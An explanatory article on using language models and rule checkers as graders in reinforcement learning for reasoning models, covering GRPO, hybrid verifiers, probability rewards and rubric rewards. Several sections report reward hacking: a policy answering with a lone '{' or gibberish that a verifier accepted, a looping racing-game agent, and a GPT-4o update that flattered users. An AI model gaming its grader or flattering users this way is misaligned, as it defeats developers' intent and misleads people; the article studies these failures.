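# Language models as graders in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and the failures they can cause

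## What a grader does in reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers first train the model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is a sum with a known answer, the grader can be a few lines of code. Nobody can write such code for an essay or a medical explanation, so developers often use a second language model as the grader.

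During reinforcement learning, the grader's score is the only information the model gets about what counts as a good answer. If the grader scores long answers too generously, the model learns to write long answers, even if its developers don't want them.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the grader a verifier. A rollout is one answer from the policy and the reasoning and tool use behind it, and the reward is the number that the verifier gives the rollout. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a loop in which the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes the successful behaviour more likely.

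DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions, and the policy answered each one 16 times, so a program had to score 512 rollouts per step. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer, which the policy had to put in a fixed format, with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to rollouts that kept their reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although no reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

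A raw reward is hard to act on. A correct answer to an easy question tells the training algorithm little, and a correct answer to a question the policy usually fails tells it a lot. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

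$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the text in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for the other six.

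Under this formula, correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer in the group. A single correct answer among eight gets about +2.65, while seven correct answers get about +0.38 each. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

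GRPO also limits how much the model changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a rollout. A second term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible texts. Neither limit depends on whether an answer is correct, which affects the update only through the reward. In the example above, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is therefore reinforced exactly as strongly as a right one.

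### Exact checks and soft verifiers

An exact check is a verifier program that applies a fixed rule to the answer. Proof checkers, unit tests and answer-matching rules are exact checks. A soft verifier uses learned or probabilistic judgment instead. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, is a soft verifier regardless of what it reads besides the answer. The common kinds of verifier are as follows, roughly from hardest to softest.

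| Verifier | How it reaches a verdict | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a proof in a formal language | The formal statement has to express the intended problem |
| Unit test | Runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs | The inputs have to cover the cases that matter |
| Answer-matching rule | Extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer | The reference answer, and the rule's treatment of other notations |
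| Judge with a reference answer | A language model decides whether the answer agrees with the reference | The reference answer, and the model's reading of both |
| Judge with a rubric | A language model marks each item on a weighted list of criteria as met or not met | The criteria, and the model's reading of the answer |
| Judge alone | A language model rates the answer with nothing to compare it with | The model's own knowledge and taste |

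The order ranks verifiers by how much judgment goes into the verdict, not by how often they err. A proof checker can certify a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Unit tests can check too little. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that, on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. Their survey concludes that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

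Papers also use "soft" for rewards that can take values between 0 and 1. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained policies with a judge and a reference answer. The soft reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the first word-piece of its verdict, and the binary reward is the verdict itself. Both come from a soft verifier in the sense used here. A program can also give fractional rewards, for instance by measuring how many words two answers share.

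A judge's scores are also partly random. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, points out that the spread of scores within a group reflects both real differences between answers and variation in the judge's scoring. GRPO divides by that spread, so it can turn small accidental differences into advantages as large as those from real differences.

### Errors and reward hacking

A grader makes a false negative when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. A spell checker makes the first error when it underlines a correctly spelled surname, and the second when it passes "form" where the writer meant "from". In mathematics, the classic false negative is an answer-matching rule that rejects "0.5" because its reference answer is "1/2". The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and the false-positive rate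 is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so neither rate alone gives the share of all verdicts that are wrong.

Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training without doing the intended task, or while doing it worse. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, describes the field's stock example in *OpenAI's o3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. A program that learned to play a motorboat racing game got its reward for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race.

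False positives can lead to hacking when the wrong answers a verifier accepts share some feature, such as an opening phrase, that the policy already produces occasionally. Updates can then reinforce that feature. Gupta and Joshi call such false positives exploitable, provided the policy can produce the feature often enough for training to pick it up. If the verifier instead accepts wrong answers at random, the policy has no pattern to repeat.

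### From human preferences to checkable answers

Today's learned graders descend from models that replaced human judges. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. Part of the appeal was the low price, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. The same method, by then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was later used to train ChatGPT. The network that predicts preferences is called a reward model, and it usually outputs a single number. By the definition above, it is a soft verifier, near the "judge alone" end of the scale.

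A reward model imitates people imperfectly, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds the places where the imitation fails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels, and the policy trained against a proxy only. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed a simple curve,

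$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the losses catch up with it. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The gold model is itself only a model, so the curve shows how two graders come apart and does not measure what people would have thought of the answers.

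Researchers call this over-optimization. Lambert's course lecture on the subject, *Lecture 9*, distinguishes it from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same test, whereas an over-optimized model improves on new examples too, but the test no longer measures what its designers wanted. Lambert gives a real example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025, which praised nearly anything a user wrote. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. A training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards, while the company's offline tests still showed good results.

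More preference data gives some protection, but the amount needed rises steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the Gao set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The amount of optimization the data can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires roughly squaring that number.

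The alternative was to train without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, called this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty for drift, but scored answers with a function that returned 10 if the answer was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. Adding a reward model's scores to the exact check made the results noisier. Over-optimization still occurred with exact checks. When the developers loosened the drift penalty, average scores across the wider set of tests usually fell.

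Two months later, DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous. Its developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack these models in large-scale training. For general requests, which rules could not grade, they used reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They reported that training longer with these reward models could lead to reward hacking.

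### Why developers want more gradable data

That caution limits which tasks a model can be trained on. RLVR works where an answer key or a test exists, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, observes that no program can verify correctness for most real-world tasks. The supply of useful problems also shrinks as models improve, because a problem that the policy always solves gives a group of equal rewards and no update. A problem it never solves has the same effect. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) calls this the zero-advantage trap and generates new problems from hard ones to escape it. In a matched comparison, its method scored 69.2, against 65.3 for training on the original hard problems. Training on plain synthetic problems scored 63.9, so adding problems did not help by itself. *Golden Goose* (2026) instead converts textbooks and other unverifiable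 text from the internet into tasks that a program can check.

The other way to get more data is to accept a softer grader, and most developers now do some of both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes grading with rules where possible and with a learned model for the rest. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers used rules, a judge given a reference answer, and a preference-trained reward model. They added the judge partly to avoid the false negatives of strict rules. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases still grade the tasks that are easy to verify, but the policy itself replaces the reward models that output only a number. It judges the harder tasks using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers.

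Some developers avoid softer verifiers. The team behind Mellum 2 trained only on prompts with an unambiguous programmatic check because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a separate reward model's noise could have dominated the training signal. Despite its title, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists a strong dependence on the verifier's quality as a drawback of moving to rubrics. Softer verifiers still have an obvious appeal for a company that wants to scale up training. When OpenAI's o3 model came out in April 2025, Lambert wrote that they would have given OpenAI more data to train on, and guessed that they might also explain the model's odd hallucinations.

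## Checking answers against a key, by rule and by language model

The usual verifiers for questions with a known answer are rules that match the response to that answer. These rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, especially outside mathematics. A language model can accept many of the correct answers that the rules reject, but it makes errors of its own, and a policy can sometimes learn to exploit those errors.

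### How answer matching works

An answer-matching program first extracts the final answer from the policy's text. It then normalizes the answer, which means rewriting it in a standard form, and compares the result with the reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the procedure as

$$E(q, r, a_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where q is the question, r is the response and a_ref is the reference answer. The function ε picks out the final answer, and ψ normalizes and compares, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

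Extracting the answer is easiest when the policy puts it in a fixed place, such as a box drawn in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Reasoning models often state and revise intermediate results, so a program that searches the text for an answer can pick up the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

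Normalization for mathematics involves repairing small syntax errors, unifying notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units agree. Many checkers do only some of this. The simplest ones compare text, so "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". A checker with an algebra library can turn both into the same number, but it still needs a rule for every other kind of variation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which match only if the program can convert units. Other answers match only in context, such as 0.5π and 90°, which are the same if the question asks for an angle.

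Answers take more varied forms in other subjects. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues show a rule checker rejecting "4.9 N·m" because the reference answer was "4.9 J", although a joule is a newton-metre. The checker also rejected a full sentence that gave two gas pressures as 30.0 and 26.32 torr, where the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr".

Looser comparison rules fix some of these cases but create new errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. The auditors also rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Readers therefore can't tell how strict a training run's grading was from the name of the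 library alone.

### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule checkers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected answers from several models, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some for science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

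The results use two standard measures. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, or one minus the false-negative rate. On answers from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, all three checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on mathematics. Their recall varied much more:

| Training set | Verl checker (mainly text matching) | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
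|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The paper highlights an average recall of 86% on mathematics, but that figure is for the text-matching checker. The other two checkers average 92% to 93%. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the better checkers miss about half of the correct answers, so the case for a softer verifier is much stronger there than in mathematics.

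Recall also falls as the answering model gets stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder questions, whose answers tend to be complicated expressions that the rules misjudge. A rule checker can therefore become a worse grader as the policy improves during training.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a rule checker's rejections that were mistaken. They collected 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a common rule checker, had rejected, and asked two language models to regrade them. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of those confirmed all but one. The checker's recall could still be fairly high. If a policy gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker rejects the 200 wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones, then 80 of its 280 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes. The most common cause of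 mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

These mistakes waste training data because they create more groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong on about 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of the prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

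### Letting a model review the rejections

A rule checker's acceptances are nearly always right and its rejections often aren't, so a language model needs to review only the rejections. In this hybrid design, an answer earns the reward if either the rule or the model accepts it. If the rule has recall R, and the model accepts a share m of the correct answers that the rule rejected, the hybrid has a recall of

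$$R + (1 - R)\,m$$

For example, the Hugging Face checker has a recall of 0.935 on DeepScaleR. Huang and colleagues paired it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that accepted half of the correct answers the checker had rejected. The formula predicts a combined recall of 0.9675, and they measured 0.968. Precision fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%. On its own, the small model recognized only 77% of correct answers, because small models can overthink simple comparisons. In the combined checker, the rule handles these easy cases, so the model is needed only for harder ones.

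They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR with each verifier. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rule alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid run took 25.7% more training time, but the rule-only run still scored lower when given more compute. An earlier recipe had reached 53.2% with easier data and a tenth as much of it, so the larger dataset had brought little benefit under rule-based grading.

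### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the model in the hybrid grader. They sampled many verdicts from this 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on them. On the answers that the rule had rejected, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

In training, the improved verifier did worse than the original. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's rewards surged, and GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{", or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 55.6%, barely above the rule-only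 run.

The same thing happened on two other training sets. When trained on Skywork-OR1, the policy reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with the rule alone. When trained on WebInstruct-Verified, it scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its score before training.

The fixed test could not have predicted this because its answers came from models that had never trained against the verifier, so answers like "{" would have been rare or absent. During reinforcement learning, once the policy produces an answer by chance and the verifier accepts it, training makes that answer more likely, however unusual it is. A verifier can therefore become more accurate on typical answers while becoming easier to fool with strange ones.

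Fine-tuning does not always have this result. Huang and colleagues reported no hacking with two verifiers that other groups had fine-tuned, General-Verifier and a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify. In the xVerify run, the gap between the verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004. Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify giving its verdict directly, without written reasoning that an odd answer could disrupt. They therefore recommend such verifiers, which they call discriminative, over those that reason first.

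However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The xVerify model was also twice as large as the hacked verifier, more accurate to begin with and trained on different data. General-Verifier, which does reason first, wasn't hacked either. A verifier may avoid being hacked only because the policy never finds its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect this happened with their original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which accepted simple nonsense answers in separate tests.

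### How developers build model verifiers

A verifier is easier to build than a model that can solve the problems, because the verifier is given the reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, GPT-4o and an open model with 72 billion parameters agreed on whether answers matched expert-written references, with a kappa above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for other subjects. Developers can therefore use a large model to label answers and train a small one to reproduce the labels.

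General-Verifier, from Ma and colleagues, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.0. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, it generates reasoning followed by a verdict of true or false. Ma and colleagues also built a training set to go with it, starting from about 5 million items collected from the web. They used Gemini models to find questions with short, checkable answers, then removed those that Gemini solved in all eight attempts or in none. This left about 230,000 questions in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

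The verifier in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* has 7 billion parameters and gives a yes or no without reasoning. It was trained on 160,000 judged answers from a reinforcement learning run in which a 72-billion-parameter model acted as the judge. These include badly formatted answers that the policy wrote while it was still learning. The developers took mathematics questions from Chinese school materials and other questions from college-level exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and civil engineering. The exam questions were multiple-choice, and the developers removed the options to make them open-ended. By their count, a rule that matches a single number can check only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject ones.

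Chen and colleagues built xVerify to score benchmarks, not for use in training. It reads the whole response, so it also extracts the final answer. Its training data consists of responses from 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and people checked the harder cases. Chen and colleagues added variety by renumbering multiple-choice options, rewriting mathematical answers in equivalent forms and rephrasing the sentence that states the answer. On xVerify's test set, the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o and 79.6% for the best rule-based tool.

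TinyV, from Xu and colleagues, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for hybrid grading, in which it checks only the answers that the rule rejects. It was trained on a balanced set of 159,000 examples that included artificial false negatives. A version that reasoned before answering was too slow to use in training.

A grader that scores well on its developer's own test can do worse on other tests. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested General-Verifier on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to match. It accepted 49.5% of the correct responses and 6.3% of the wrong ones. The best rule checker accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones.

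### What model verifiers add, and what they cost

Several of these projects trained the same policy on the same questions twice, once with a rule checker and once with a model verifier. The scores below are percentages.

| Source | Training questions | Test | Rule only | With a model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics | Six mathematics tests | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Science and other subjects | GPQA Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 |
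| Xu and colleagues | Mathematics with hard-to-match answers | Four mathematics tests | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Many subjects | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | School mathematics | Held-out questions | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | College exams | Held-out questions | 26.3 | 28.1 |

The gains range from about 2 to 4.5 points, and some depend heavily on the choice of test. In the TinyV comparison, nearly all of the improvement came from a test that the developers built from questions with hard-to-match answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average of the other three tests changed by only 0.2 points. But Prime Verifier graded those three tests, so their scores would not include any extra correct answers in formats that it rejects.

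The gains in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* are harder to interpret. Its rule checked only whether the reference text appeared in the answer, which is cruder than the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested. As the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, the score on the college questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% for the policy trained with the rule, and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% for the one trained with the model verifier. The decline could have happened because the policy learned to mention several possible answers, which would satisfy the rule but fail the final test, though the paper doesn't investigate this. The 72-billion-parameter model that had taught the verifier also graded the final test, so the grader was not independent.

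In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the rule checker accepted 22.2% and General-Verifier accepted 78.7%. This measure favours General-Verifier, which learned from Gemini's verdicts, but the gap is still large. Replacing the rule checker with General-Verifier in training improved scores surprisingly little, by 0.4 to 2.0 points across the four sets of tests in the comparison. Broadening the training questions mattered at least as much. A separate 7-billion-parameter policy scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 points higher on the graduate-level test SuperGPQA when it trained on all subjects instead of mathematics alone. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they may not show how much a flexible verifier helps with open-ended answers.

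Small verifiers are much cheaper to run than large commercial models. TinyV added 6% to the cost of training, and the reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 25.7% to training time. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to grade their test set of 6,122 answers. At that rate, grading all 8,192 rollouts in one of Huang and colleagues' training steps would cost about $17.50, or nearly $9,000 over 500 steps.

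### Combining an exact check with a finer score

Yes-or-no verdicts, whether from a rule or a model, still leave some groups of answers with equal rewards. Tao and colleagues address this with HERO, which uses a reward model's scores to rank answers that the rule scores the same. The reward model is too lenient to use alone, since at one threshold it accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

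HERO uses the rule's verdict to set a narrow range for the reward, and the reward model's score to choose a point within it:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best among answers to the same prompt with the same verdict. The constants α and β set the widths of the two ranges. Suppose both are 0.05, and the rule rejects three answers with reward-model scores of −2, 1 and 4. Their rewards are −0.05, 0 and 0.05. If the rule accepts two other answers with scores of 3 and 5, their rewards are 0.95 and 1.05. The rejected answer that scored 4 gets a lower reward than the accepted answer that scored 3 because the rule's verdict determines which range an answer's reward falls in.

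That protection disappears when the rule rejects every answer in the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 become advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, whatever the value of α. The reward model's scores alone then determine the update, on the prompts where the rule provides no check on them. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Standard GRPO's division cancels this weight too, so the weight can only matter in variants that skip the division.

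HERO nevertheless did better in the reported results than either the rule or the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems that a rule can easily check. On four mathematics tests, it averaged 56.4% with the reward model alone, 58.3% with the rule alone and 62.0% with HERO. On problems with hard-to-match answers, training with the rule alone lowered the score slightly, from 48.2% to 47.4%. The reward model alone reached 55.1% and HERO 56.8%, so most of HERO's improvement over the rule came from the reward model. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear benefit.

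HERO corrects false negatives less fully than a hybrid verifier does. With α at 0.05, it gives a reward of at most 0.05 to a correct answer that the rule rejects, while a hybrid verifier gives the full reward if the language model judges the answer correct.

The HERO and TinyV experiments also gave conflicting results on whether developers need training questions with hard-to-match answers. Both used the same 250-question test of such problems. In the TinyV experiments, with the baseline rule checker, training on hard-to-match questions gave a score of 58.6%, against 53.0% for easy-to-match ones. With HERO, training on easy-to-match questions gave the higher score, 73.2% against 59.0%. The HERO experiments drew both kinds of question from one collection, while the TinyV experiments compared two datasets, which may also have differed in difficulty.

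### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another group of methods removes the verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) argues that a model verifier has to be strong, can be hacked and takes up memory throughout training. In its method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the policy would then give the reference answer.

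This is closely related to exact matching. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, a the answer that the policy would sample and a* the reference answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The average reward from a strict text match equals the average probability of the reference answer, but using the probability as the reward gives a less noisy signal. If a piece of reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, it always gets a reward of 0.3, instead of sometimes 1 and usually 0. These rewards also differ between rollouts when every sampled answer would have been wrong, so the policy can still learn from the prompt.

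The method's main weakness is that it handles alternative wordings as poorly as a strict text match, since the equation shows that the two rewards are equivalent. After reasoning that leads to "4.9 N·m", the model may assign little probability to the equivalent "4.9 J". Long reference answers are also a problem, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces. An answer of 20 word-pieces, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.12. In this plain form, the method therefore suits short answers with one natural wording.

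VeriFree's developers report that it matches or beats verifier-based training on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA and mathematics tests, with less compute. The first three are multiple-choice tests, where the correct option has a single standard label, so they give little evidence of how well the method handles varied wording. *RLPR* (2025) also uses a probability reward. It trains on the non-mathematical questions that Ma and colleagues collected and uses their General-Reasoner model as one of its baselines. *GeneralThinker* (2026), which presents a more recent likelihood-guided method, also criticizes final-answer rewards in general for giving every part of a rollout the same credit, regardless of which steps were good. It reports the best overall results among the reinforcement learning methods it compared on 11 benchmarks.

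Without a separate judge, the policy can't use a stray symbol to get a wrong answer marked correct. But the reward still depends entirely on the answer key, and keys contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of questions about writing database queries, 62% of which had annotation errors. When the reference answer is wrong, a probability reward trains the policy to reproduce the mistake.

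## Grading with rubrics when there is no answer key

Every method described so far needs a reference answer, but many useful requests don't have one. Two doctors can give the same patient good advice in different words, so no single text can serve as the answer key. A rubric instead lists what a good answer should do. The judge can then check, for example, whether an answer names a safe dose, which is easier than deciding how good the whole answer is.

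### From criteria to a reward

Either people or language models can write the criteria, and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, a project described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), used both. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, which is a mistake that a good answer avoids. The reward is

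$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. With positive weights, dividing by their total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If the rubric has one criterion and a program checks it, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

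One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer puts a full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 because correcting too quickly is risky. The table below shows how two invented answers score on four criteria adapted from the question's rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection. Answer B mentions those risks and notes how severe the acidosis is, but recommends the full 780 mEq.

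| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that the first correction should be partial | 0.7 (important) | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 (optional) | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 (pitfall) | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 2.9, so answer A earns 1.7 / 2.9, or 0.59, and answer B earns 1.2 / 2.9, or 0.41. Answer B gets a substantial reward even though it recommends five times the right dose. If the other answers in its group scored lower, GRPO would reinforce answer B.

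Some rubrics instead give a pitfall a negative weight and mark it when the mistake is present. If the weight is −0.9 and the total is divided by the sum of the positive weights only, answer A earns (1.7 − 0.9) / 2.0, or 0.40, and answer B earns 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15. For this rubric, the new score is always 1.45 times the old one minus 0.45. GRPO's advantage formula cancels both the multiplication and the subtraction, so the two versions train the policy identically. They differ if developers raise negative scores to zero, because all answers that scored below zero then tie.

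The sign of a negative criterion is easy to get wrong. The judge's instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) define "met" on a negative criterion as meaning that the bad behaviour is present, whereas *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) codes a pitfall as 1 when the answer avoids the mistake. Either convention works, but combining one convention's marks with the other's weights would reward the policy for making mistakes. The example rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues show how this could happen. Two of their pitfalls have a weight of −1, but the medical one begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a bad answer, and the science one begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", which describes a good one. In training, Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem by wording pitfalls positively and giving them positive weights.

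### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried the formula above, but got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings given without a rubric. On GPQA Diamond, the relative gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the grader wasn't independent of the training judge. GPQA doesn't have this problem because it is multiple-choice.

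In another experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

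A rubric written without a reference answer was much better than nothing, but only about as useful as giving the judge the reference answer. Letting the rubric writer see a reference added 3.9 points, so the best automatic rubrics still depended on someone having a good answer. Using GPT-4o, a better rubric writer, made up part of the difference, and its rubrics led to a score of 34.2% without any references.

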